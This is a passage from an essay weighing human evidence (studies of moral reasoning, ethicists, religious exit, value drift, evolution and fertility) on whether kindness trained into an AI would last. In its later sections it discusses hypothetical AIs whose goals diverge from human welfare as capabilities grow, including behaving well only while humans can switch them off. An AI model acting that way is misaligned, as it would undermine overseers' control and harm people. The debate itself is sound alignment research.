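More intelligent people may also extend their concern more evenly to strangers. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* examined several groups, including effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with what they give. People who scored higher on tests of reasoning tended to favour helping that was more equitable and did more good per pound, as did people who scored higher on empathy. Many of these links were too weak to rule out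 chance, especially in the smaller samples. Links with how much people said they helped others in general were often weaker, and some were negative. Reasoning may therefore have more to do with whom people help, and how effectively, than with how often they help.

### Moral reasoning and moral conduct

Kohlberg's stages suggest that ability might also lead to kindness because people who reason better about right and wrong might act better. James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test as a simpler alternative to Kohlberg's interviews. It presents dilemmas such as Heinz's and has people choose which considerations matter most. They score higher if they choose considerations of principle over approval or the law.

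The psychologist David Lykken asked whether the test measured anything except verbal ability. Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (1995) examined this question in two samples of intellectually gifted adolescents, who scored well above others of their age. Their verbal ability appeared to account for the difference. Recognising the most principled sentence on a list depends partly on understanding it. Stephen Thoma and colleagues (1999) replied that test scores still predicted people's views on moral questions after controlling for verbal ability. Both can be right if the test measures moral understanding only in people who read well, and otherwise measures reading ability.

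High scores on tests of moral reasoning predict behaviour poorly. Augusto Blasi (1980) reviewed about 75 studies of moral reasoning and conduct. Roughly three quarters found some link in the expected direction, but the links were mostly modest, and the evidence was mixed on whether better reasoners were more honest.

The largest differences appear between offenders and everyone else. Geert Jan Stams and colleagues (2006) pooled 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral reasoning than other young people. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence and social background. If scores follow a bell curve, the average delinquent reasons less maturely than about 78 per cent of other adolescents. But committing crimes may also change how a young person talks about right and wrong. When Eveline van Vugt and colleagues (2011)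 pooled 19 studies of people who had already offended, more mature moral development correlated only 0.11 with not reoffending.

More intelligent people may even hold their moral values less firmly. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates gave people tests of cognitive ability and a questionnaire on *moral foundations*, the broad concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, that some psychologists think underlie moral judgement. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who scored higher on the tests endorsed all these values less strongly. The pattern appeared in two separate studies and was similar in men and women.

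This seems to contradict the Swedish evidence, in which more intelligent men gave more to charity and described themselves as more altruistic. The way people answer questionnaires may explain part of the difference. One version of the moral foundations questionnaire includes the claim that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Someone who immediately thinks of several worse things will agree less strongly, but may still be gentler with animals. People with lower test scores also tend to agree more with survey statements, regardless of their content. But the result could also reflect a real difference in moral concern. Someone can give to charity every month out of a mild preference and readily stop when it becomes expensive, and neither tax records nor questionnaires would reveal this in advance.

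### Reasoning in one's own favour

Intelligence could do harm if people use it to justify what they already wanted to do. For example, a manager who wants to dismiss a difficult employee can usually find a reason, and intelligence helps them find a more convincing one.

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested a political version of this worry on 1,111 Americans. Some of them saw results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because only 75 per cent of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others. It can seem to work because 223 is the largest of the four numbers. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the harm.

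Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime falling in some cities and rising in others. In some versions the figures favoured the ban and in others they counted against it. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accepted the obvious reading if it suited them, and worked through the percentages until they found the mistake if it did not. The researchers called this selective use of skill *motivated numeracy*.

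If the same thing happened with kindness, a more capable mind would be better at explaining away the claims of anyone it found inconvenient. But Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with preregistered predictions and methods, and did not confirm the most alarming part of the result, that numerate people were more biased by their politics than others. The original comparison relied on few highly numerate people in each version of the task, so chance could easily have exaggerated the difference.

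The evidence for the bias itself is stronger. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) pooled 51 experiments in which people judged information that helped or hurt their political side, and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25, similar among liberals and conservatives. Together with the results from the students who judged the German car more harshly than the Ford, this suggests that more intelligent people favour their own side about as much as anyone else does. A more intelligent manager may be no more eager than a less intelligent one to think badly of an employee, but the employee will find her reasons harder to answer.

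## What reflection does to values learned in childhood

A manager who thinks up good reasons for dismissing an inconvenient employee is reasoning, but she reflects on her values only when she asks whether she wants to go on being someone who treats people this way. Ethicists ask such questions for a living. If reflection weakens or strengthens the kindness people learned as children, ethicists should behave differently from their colleagues.

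### Ethics professors

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments at American universities. They first asked how good or bad various acts were, and then asked the professors what they did themselves. On three of the issues, Schwitzgebel and Rust report these answers:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
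|---|---|---|---|
| Think it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think it bad not to register as an organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Have a donor symbol on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Think it bad to lose regular contact with one's mother | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Speak to her at least twice a month | 70% | 74% | 83% |

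Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but they were not reliably less likely to have eaten mammal meat at their last dinner. More of them said they ate no such meat at all (27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent), so the stricter view may have influenced some of them. Professors may flatter themselves in a survey, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent them three emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists answered 1.9 on average, compared with 1.8 and 1.9 for the other two groups. Ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the study's eight issues.

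These results suggest that studying moral philosophy doesn't make people good, but they also give little evidence that reflection destroys early values. Ethicists know the arguments against giving family special treatment, yet they were as likely as anyone else to think it bad to lose touch with their mothers. They held stricter views on animals and charity than their colleagues did, but behaved about the same.

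The comparison assumes that ethicists started out much like other professors. If people who find morality difficult are more likely to study it, ethicists may have started at a lower level and improved through reflection. Chemists also think about how to live, so the two groups may differ less in how much they reflect than you would expect from their job titles.

In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), Schoenegger and Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues on nearly all the issues, and on some they held more lenient views. Vegetarianism was the exception, since ethicists disapproved more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it. The conclusion that one should give up meat may be easier to act on than most in ethics, because it calls for a specific step someone can take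 at the next meal.

### Arguments in the classroom

Teachers can test the effect of an argument more directly, because they can decide which students hear it. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students from four philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

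The three researchers disagreed about what they would find. Schwitzgebel had seen that ethicists' opinions had little effect on what they ate, and he predicted no detectable change in what students bought. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a philosopher well known for his arguments against eating meat, expected students to buy less meat, and they were right. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

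All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and many students had watched at least part of a film about factory farms. The students may have been imitating a teacher or reacting to the film. A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), used mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showed the film to only half of the students. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases, and the assistants' own diets made no detectable difference. Students who had not seen the film cut back less, from 30 to 25 per cent, a drop that only just reached statistical significance. The receipts came from only 113 of the students who had taken the class.

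The students changed their opinions more than what they bought. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent afterwards. But those who agreed still bought meat in 20 per cent of their purchases, not far below the 26 per cent among those who did not. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found a wider gap, as the film greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate.

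It is also unclear how long such changes last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and health. An analysis of the first year suggested that the students slowly returned to their old diet. A later analysis of more than 100,000 meals over three years found a drop of 5.6 percentage points in the share of meals with meat and no sign of a reversal.

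Most of these students had probably grown up eating meat and learning that cruelty is wrong. After reading the article, which applied that value to eating meat, they changed the habit a little on average. There is no sign that they resolved the conflict by deciding that cruelty was acceptable.

People seem harder to persuade once they have committed to an answer. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, against it, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Most participants kept their first answer whatever they read, and they rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

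But the first answer may not have expressed a firm value. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, each about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants changed about half of their ratings and switched sides in 14 per cent of cases, mostly without having found a reason to. Few people are taught as children how to resolve such dilemmas, so these answers may be less stable than values people have lived by since childhood.

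### Noticing that kindness stops nearby

The child drowning in a pond is a better test of kindness, because people who notice that they neglect children abroad can either care more about distant children or care less about nearby ones. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) presented Singer's argument about the pond together with an evolutionary explanation of why people favour victims who are close to them. The argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a picture of a single child in need.

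Schwitzgebel writes in Nautilus that moving stories about rescued children raised donations in his experiments, but his team's philosophical arguments never did. He and Fiery Cushman then asked other people to send in better ones. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* describes tests of 90 arguments they collected this way. In the first test, 2,161 people could give away part of a possible $10 bonus. Those who read one of five promising arguments gave about $1 more than those who read an unrelated text.

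In the second test, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 arguments. The arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described exactly what a gift would do, or stressed how much good a small sum could achieve. Appeals to the equal worth of all people predicted donations less well. This suggests that readers gave more because a distant child became easier to picture, and not mainly because they wanted to be consistent. Shard theorists would expect this, because they think caring responses depend on features of the situation that activate them.

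But all these arguments favoured kindness. To find out whether reflection can also destroy it, researchers would need to present equally skilful arguments for selfishness. Economics courses come closest, because many of them portray people as self-interested. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) found that economics students cooperated less than others. But Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003), who studied real donations by students in Zurich, concluded that less generous students chose such courses in the first place. Daniele Girardi and colleagues later tested students before and after economics courses and found no detectable effect on how selfish they were. Ordinary economics teaching, which rarely aims to make students selfish, apparently does not persuade many of them to stop caring about others.

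### Leaving a religion

A few hours of discussion is a weak influence compared with an upbringing. Many parents spend years teaching their children a religion, and a large minority of those children give it up. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) studied this for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It found that 56 per cent of American adults still identify with their childhood religion, while 35 per cent have left it, including 20 per cent who now have no religion (Word&Way, *Why Do Some People Stay in Their Religion and Others Leave?*). Of those who switch or leave, 85 per cent do so before they are 30 (Deseret News, 2025).

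Reflection explains only some of these departures. The Dialog reports that just under half of those who left said they had stopped believing what their religion taught, and 38 per cent said they had gradually drifted away. People could give more than one reason. People can drift away without examining their beliefs, for example if they move house and stop going to church. Those whose childhood experience of religion was good were also more likely to stay, although a good experience isn't evidence that a doctrine is true.

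More intelligent people tend to be somewhat less religious. Miron Zuckerman, Jordan Silberman and Judith Hall (2013) found this pattern when they pooled 63 studies. The association was stronger for belief than for attendance, and weaker among people below college age. Zuckerman and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with 83 studies and put the correlation for students and other adults between −0.20 and −0.23. At −0.20, about 44 of every 100 people in the more intelligent half would be in the more religious half, compared with 50 if intelligence and religiosity were unrelated. A tendency to check intuitive answers explained part of the link, but education did not.

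The weaker link in younger people fits the idea that able children start out sharing their parents' faith and some later reason their way out of it. But these are correlations, mostly from Western countries. In a mostly atheist society, able people might be the ones who reason their way into belief.

Some people leave a religion because of a value it taught them. Bob Altemeyer and Bruce Hunsberger (1997) interviewed Canadian students who had grown up in very religious homes and then rejected their faith, which often led to painful arguments with their families. Many said they could no longer make themselves believe. Altemeyer and Hunsberger thought the students' churches had helped to cause this by teaching them to value the truth. The students used that value to judge the religious beliefs they had learned as children, and kept the part of their training they could still defend.

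### Political views after leaving home

Parents pass on politics as well as religion. M. Kent Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers (2009) used a study that began in 1965 with American high-school seniors and their parents, and followed the seniors until many had children. Children resembled their parents most when the family often discussed politics and the parents' views were consistent. Children who had adopted their parents' views by the time they left home changed less as adults.

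Using some of the same data, Elias Dinas (2014) found that children of very political parents were more likely to adopt their parents' party, but also more likely to abandon it as young adults. His explanation was that these children care about politics, so they notice new arguments and new company, especially at university.

Twin studies also suggest that leaving home affects political attitudes. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that the shared home accounted for much of the similarity between adolescent twins' attitudes, while genes explained almost none of it. In young adults who had left home, the influence of the shared home fell sharply and genetic differences began to have an effect. Reflection could produce this result if people with different temperaments find different arguments convincing. A change of friends could also produce it, since people who leave home choose their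 own company.

Adults change much less. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions that an American survey asked the same people three times, at two-year intervals. Suppose a woman supports stricter gun laws the first time and opposes them the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If she has a settled view and her second answer was a temporary departure from it, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does. For most questions, the answers fitted settled views better. Lasting changes were more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

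If these patterns also hold for moral values, most revision of what parents taught happens in the first decade or so after childhood. After that, people may still reflect, but they seldom reach a different conclusion that lasts.

### Values that depend on disputed beliefs

A boy may learn not to work on Sundays because God forbids it, and not to pull his sister's hair because it hurts her. If he stops believing in God, he loses his reason for the first rule. He is unlikely ever to lose his reason for the second, because pulling hair does hurt. Reflection should therefore remove values that rest on disputed factual claims more easily than it removes direct concern for others.

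Studies of people who have left religion provide some support for this. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Former believers tended to differ from both other groups, as though some effects of religion had outlasted the belief. In a sample of more than 31,000 New Zealanders, those who had left religion were still relatively likely to do things like volunteering. A 2024 Pew report found that 83 per cent of Americans with no religion, most of whom had grown up with one, said the wish to avoid hurting people was important when they decided between right and wrong.

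But the same report found that people with no religion volunteered less than religious people did. People who leave a congregation lose contact with others who would ask them to help, so less volunteering need not mean less concern. Atheists and agnostics took part in civic life about as much as religious people, or more, while those who described their religion as "nothing in particular" took part less. If atheists and agnostics are more likely to have left religion after thinking it through, then drifting away seems to reduce helpfulness more than reflection does, though the survey did not test that explanation.

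Attitudes to homosexuality changed quickly by comparison. Dawn Baunach (2012) estimated that most of the growth in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds rather than from younger generations replacing older ones. Many opponents had relied on claims about what God wants or what would happen to families. Americans did not come to approve of cruelty in similar numbers over those years. Many people changed their minds after a friend or relative came out, so concern for someone they knew may have changed more minds than doubts about doctrine did.

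A moral judgement can seem to survive the loss of the beliefs behind it when the person still holds one of them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who secretly slept together once, using contraception, and were glad they had. Most people said it was wrong and mentioned risks such as birth defects. When an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many still said it was wrong but could not explain why. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) later found that most people did not believe that the couple had come to no harm, so their condemnation still depended on a factual belief.

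Concern for others also depends partly on beliefs. Someone who becomes convinced that lobsters feel no pain may stop worrying about how they are cooked, and slave owners told themselves that enslaved people suffered less than the owners would have in their place. Direct concern is probably still more robust than a rule about Sundays, but people can reason about who deserves it. The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, because these researchers did not set out to compare the two kinds of value in the same people before and after they questioned their upbringing.

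### Alice and Rick

Turner used a religious conversion to explain how values can change without honest reflection. He said *value drift* occurs when reinforcement substantially changes the balance of power among the shards that a person's everyday situations activate. In his example, Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. Being with Rick is rewarding, so she develops shards that favour whatever makes him happy and makes him like her, and converting would do both.

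Alice would reject the idea of changing her beliefs to please her boyfriend, Rick, because it conflicts with her other values. So the shards concerned with Rick influence her indirectly. She thinks that going to church with him would be respectful and might be interesting, and that she can stop if she feels herself being persuaded. She goes, enjoys the company and Rick's pleasure, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led her to go. Over time she develops a religious shard, and eventually she converts. She could sincerely explain her reasons at every step.

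One commenter objected that the shards in this story are too clever. If they all draw on the same knowledge of the world, the atheist shard should foresee the conversion as easily as the shards that want it. Turner replied that some planning is probably unconscious, so not every shard notices every plan, but he said he was unsure how this worked. Another commenter suggested that Alice may end up in church without any hidden plan, by putting together thoughts that none of her values strongly opposes, such as sitting next to Rick.

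The story is hard to check against surveys. Only 7 per cent of former Catholics in the Pew study gave marrying outside the faith as a reason for leaving, according to OSV News (2025). This might mean that few people resemble Alice, but Alice herself would not give that reason, because she thought she converted for religious reasons.

Interviews with effective altruists also suggest that the company people keep matters. An undergraduate who posts as Marisa on the Effective Altruism Forum interviewed 18 of them about value drift. Fifteen said they would stop being effective altruists if they lost their connection with the community. Three thought they had already drifted somewhat from its values, and they blamed quarrels with other members, exhaustion, or a move away from a city with an active group. None of the three said that an argument had changed their mind. The sample was small and was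 mostly very committed people, but the answers fit Byrnes's view that people keep the values their admired companions approve of.

Nine of the 18 had changed the cause they worked on. Marisa compares them with the people Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed for *Some Do Care*, a study of unusually moral lives. Those people had kept the aim of helping others for decades but changed their minds about how to do it, for example turning from prayer to political activism.

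Turner thought a mind could resist drift if it understood the process. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts the brain treats as responsible for it, so a person can try to direct attention to the thoughts worth strengthening. When a friend praises something Turner has written, he tries to dwell on the careful thinking behind it rather than the friend's approval. He had no proof that this works. In a more extreme version, a mind fully deceives itself about why it received a reward. A commenter pointed out that this would help only if dangerous rewards were rare and predictable. Alice's rewards are not rare, because they come every time Rick smiles.

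### Sudden changes of mind

A writer sympathetic to shard theory objected that people sometimes reverse long-held values at once, when a philosophical argument or an ideology persuades them. Reinforcement usually works gradually, so a value strengthened for thirty years should be hard to dislodge. Yet a woman who has always given to local charities may read one book and send all her donations abroad from then on. Her new behaviour comes from a conclusion she reached, before rewards had time to build a shard for it.

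To solve this, the writer proposed that a capable mind develops a general ability to plan and, when planning, uses its older shards as a guide to what it wants. Many shards are only reactions to particular situations, so the mind has to work out what general goal each one implies. A girl who has always been pleased when other children smile at her could conclude that she wants people to be happy or that she wants people to like her. Both readings fit her childhood equally well, but if she became a landlord, they would lead her to treat her tenants very differently.

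If this is right, early reinforcement limits what a reflective person can come to value but does not fully determine it, and a neat but mistaken argument could decide the rest. Soares has a similar fear about how an AI would interpret its own kindness. The writer also thought that a very strong value, such as love for one's child, could override an ideology a person had adopted by argument.

Sudden reversals seem uncommon. Few if any of the students who discussed meat became strict vegetarians, and Stanley's participants mostly kept their first answers. But averages can hide a few dramatic conversions, and one person who gives away half a fortune after reading a book may matter more than a thousand who choose one meal without meat. So gradual reinforcement is an incomplete account of human values, even if it describes most people most of the time.

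### Whether wisdom makes people kinder

Some people seem to become kinder through reflection, and optimists about AI hope that a more intelligent machine would do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page of the online companion to their book, that this happens in some humans but need not happen in other minds. They distinguish first-order preferences, which are what a mind wants, from second-order preferences, which are what it wants to want. In their terms, the person who enjoyed sneering but came to doubt it had a second-order preference for kindness, which is why reflection helped.

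An AI would have no reason to share that second-order preference. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. As it grew more intelligent, it would get better at making cubes, but it would not start to value friendship or justice, because that would produce fewer cubes. They expect a real AI to have a jumble of drives instead, so it might revise some of them as it grew more capable, but in ways that fit its own odd second-order preferences.

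The human evidence supports the claim that no general law describes what reflection does to values learned in childhood. Ethicists reflect a great deal but behave much like everyone else. Erika Sparrow and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments in which older adults gave away more than younger ones, but older people often have more money and fewer years in which to spend it, so the difference may have little to do with wisdom.

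When reflection does make people kinder, they usually seem to start from someone they already care about. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) traces this idea to the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend their concern for those close to them to people further away. In one well-known conversation, Mengzi tells a king who had spared a frightened ox that the king could show his own subjects the same compassion. The maker of titanium cubes could not become kinder in this way, because it has no such concern to extend.

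Shard theorists can accept all of this, because they do not rely on intelligence to create kindness. They hope training will supply concern for people first, as an upbringing does. The cube example does not address an AI that already cares about people to some degree. For such an AI, the dispute is about whether training would also make it want to go on caring. The girl who shares her toys has usually learned to want to be a generous person as well as to enjoy her friend's pleasure, and she may need both to resist a clever argument for keeping the toys.

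## What evolution shows about trained goals

Reflection can weaken a value only if someone already holds it. The evolution comparison is about an earlier failure, in which the value never forms. People never came to care about spreading their genes, and an AI trained to be kind might likewise never come to value kindness.

### From genes to drives

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit them. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, gives an example in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Suppose light-coloured moths in a sooty city have 300 offspring each, of which 1 per cent, or 3, survive to breed. A gene for dark colouring hides moths from birds and raises survival to 1.33 per cent, so a dark moth leaves 4. If the two kinds start out equally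 common and reproduce by copying themselves, dark moths make up about 88 per cent of the population after seven generations.

A gene can also spread by helping relatives who carry copies of it, as the biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964. Suppose a gene leads a woman to help raise her sister's children, and she has one fewer child but her sister has three more. Full sisters share half of the genes that vary between people, so the three extra children count as one and a half of her own. That is more than the one she gave up, so the gene spreads. Biologists call the total counted this way inclusive genetic fitness.

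Genes affect how a brain grows, and the brain produces hunger, lust, jealousy and tenderness towards babies, each of which tended to leave human ancestors with more surviving descendants. In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby urged their colleagues to stop describing animals as trying to maximise fitness. They argued that animals act on particular drives that raised fitness in the past. Nobody could have wanted inclusive genetic fitness before Hamilton introduced the concept. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts this as a difference between humans and AI systems, which may learn concepts such as honesty early in their training.

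For most of human history, people who acted on their desire for sex usually had children. The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, let them satisfy the desire without having children. The desire stayed the same, and nothing in the brain registers an error when sex does not lead to pregnancy. But birth rates in much of Europe had already fallen steeply before the pill, through late marriage, withdrawal and abortion, because couples wanted fewer children. Worldwide, the average has fallen from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two.

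### Soares's three claims

Soares noticed that people who argue about this example often conflate three claims. The first is that humans do not literally aim at inclusive genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The second is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The third, which he argued for separately, is that AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation. This claim rests on his view that kindness was an evolutionary accident.

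He thought the claim about what humans aim at should be uncontroversial, and he supported it with offers that a fitness maximiser would accept. Suppose a surgeon could replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at leading you to safe places with plenty of food. The surgeon would also make you just attractive enough to offset any harm to your chances of finding a partner. Most people would refuse, for reasons other than how many grandchildren they expected to have. Sperm banks are a real example, because men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay large sums to donate, but clinics usually have to pay donors.

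The claim about a future shaped by AI is harder to establish. Most parents love their children, which looks close to caring about genetic fitness. But Soares points out that they would probably still love children who had replaced their DNA with something else. Their love would then no longer serve fitness, just as the taste for sugar no longer leads people to eat well. An AI's goals could similarly stop serving human welfare once it had the power to remake the world.

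Soares also considers the reply that natural selection is not a person and never wanted anything, so nobody can have let it down. He agrees but does not find this comforting, because human wishes are muddled too. An AI might regard them much as people regard the "wishes" of evolution, as too incoherent to obey and not worth obeying anyway.

Soares's argument depends on how far an AI would push its goals. Parents who love their children rarely try to have as many as possible, because they also want sleep, money and friends. An AI with many moderate concerns might also stop short of extremes. Soares expects that it wouldn't, but the history of human fertility can't settle the question, because no human has had the power he imagines an AI having.

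### Why capability might outrun alignment

The evolution comparison also supports the claim that an AI's alignment may fail when its abilities grow. Human ancestors evolved brains that could track animals, make stone tools and manage allies and rivals. With much the same brains, their descendants worked out orbital mechanics and flew to the Moon. These abilities worked far outside the conditions in which they had evolved, while the link between human drives and reproductive fitness weakened. Soares summarises this as capabilities generalising further than alignment, and he uses the term *sharp left turn* for a sudden rise in an AI's abilities without a matching improvement in its alignment.

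He expects this because the world corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. A hunter who misjudges deer goes hungry, and an engineer who miscalculates a rocket's course sees it crash, so both have reason to improve their thinking. A couple who use contraception get no such correction, because they haven't made a factual mistake. When a mind meets new situations, its beliefs can keep improving, but nothing brings its goals back in line with what its training favoured.

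Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, accepts part of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks an AI will learn an accurate picture of its surroundings more reliably than a general habit of being nice. But he sees no reason why developers would train an AI at a low level of intelligence and then rely on that training at a much higher one, when they can continue training it as it becomes more capable. Natural selection could not keep up with contraception in this way, because the pill spread within one to two human generations, far too quickly for genes to adjust.

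### Ability and the number of children

If growing intelligence draws people away from fitness, more intelligent people might have fewer children. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, tested this with 779,146 men born in Sweden who lived to at least 45. Nearly all had taken the military's cognitive test as young men, and the researchers used birth registers to count their children.

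Men with higher ability scores instead tended to have more children. Men in the lowest of nine ability groups had 1.41 children on average, while the groups above the middle averaged between 1.87 and 1.89. When Kolk and Barclay compared brothers, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than men in the middle group, and men in the highest group had 0.09 more. Most of the difference came from low scorers who never became fathers.

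A survey of the same men at age 30 would have wrongly suggested that more intelligent men have fewer children, because they became fathers later. Among men who had children, those in the lowest intelligence group had their first at about 27 or 28, and those in the highest at 31.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found much the same pattern in 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. More intelligent men's small fertility advantage held steady while women's education and employment rose and contraception and abortion became easier to get. If contraception had allowed these men to give up having children faster than other men, their advantage should have shrunk.

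Evidence from elsewhere often points the other way. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite a 2018 review by Charlie Reeve and colleagues, which concluded that more intelligent people in modern Western societies have fewer children and that the link grew stronger during the twentieth century. They also cite genetic studies from Iceland and Britain in which people with more of the variants associated with long education left fewer descendants. *The Bell Curve Revisited*, which looks at schooling instead of ability, reports that Americans with more schooling have fewer children, especially among women, and that the gap is wider in later generations. Among those born in 1919, the gap was tiny, with a predicted 3.6 children after 10 years of school and 3.5 after 15.

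The Scandinavian records are more complete than the surveys used in many older studies, but they cover only men, and earlier research usually found that the number of children fell most steeply with intelligence among women. The safest conclusion is that intelligence has no fixed effect on how many children people have. Kolk and Barclay suggest that able Swedish men earn more and find partners more easily, which makes them more likely to have the two or three children that many people want. If so, ability helps men get what they already wanted, much as skill at understanding what others think helps both kind and unkind children pursue their aims.

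Even the ablest group of men in these studies had fewer than two children each, in one of the richest countries in history, so the studies do not show that clever men act to maximize their fitness. The large departure from fitness happened across whole societies as they gained wealth, medicine and contraception, and it affected men at every level of ability. It came from people's collective abilities, which individual test scores do not measure.

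### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala's main objection is that selection never trained anyone to pursue fitness. He imagines breeding moths to be light. He starts with 36 light moths, 48 in-between moths and 16 dark ones, and breeds all of the light moths, three quarters of the in-between moths and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of its colour genes, the light version of the gene has a fitness of 45 copies for each one present at the start, and the dark version has 32.5. These figures measure how strongly he favoured lightness. It would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness, because whatever trait he had chosen to breed for would have had the higher fitness.

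In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot made dark moths common in English cities, and cleaner air made light ones common again. Some bacteria evolve a toxin along with its antidote and kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so the toxin disappears. Eventually the antidote does too, which makes the toxin useful again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit.

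Sotala looks at the particular traits that selection favoured and finds that people still have them. For example, most people still care for their offspring. He also disputes the claim that people had as many children as they could until contraception arrived. Foragers have long limited the size of their families by killing or neglecting newborns. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers tend to keep few children because each is a burden to carry and feed, while farmers tend to have many because children can work. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things they want, and in modern conditions this leads them to have small families.

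A commenter accepted most of these facts but rejected the conclusion. Light moths spread only when being light helped them survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target of selection. Similarly, a program learning to play Go may pick up a tactic and drop it when its opponents learn to counter it, but its training rewards winning throughout. The commenter also thought the danger was that an AI would keep the drive it always had, which had produced good behaviour only because humans could switch the AI off. On this view, the warning never depended on people acquiring new drives.

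In reply, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker version, that a drive keeps operating even when it no longer has the effect that made selection favour it, so good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee the intended result in another. The stronger version is that a trained mind will by default depart so far from its training that the original goal becomes unrecognisable, and he thinks human history does not support this. The commenter answered that the weaker version was already enough to cause alarm.

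Sotala's point supports the hope that trained kindness will last. People became vastly more capable without losing their taste for sugar, their sexual desire or their love of children. If training gave an AI real concern for people, the human example gives some reason to expect that concern to last too. But a drive that only looked like concern, such as a liking for grateful messages, would be just as likely to last, so evolution is a better warning about instilling the wrong drive than about losing the right one.

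### One selection per lifetime

Pope objects that evolution could hardly have done a better job, given how it works. Genes set up a brain that learns for decades, but most of that learning disappears when the person dies. Selection acts only through how many descendants each person leaves. Pope estimates that a brain adjusting itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, while selection makes one. A parent who sees a girl snatch a toy can respond at once, but selection can't respond to a particular choice or to the thought behind it.

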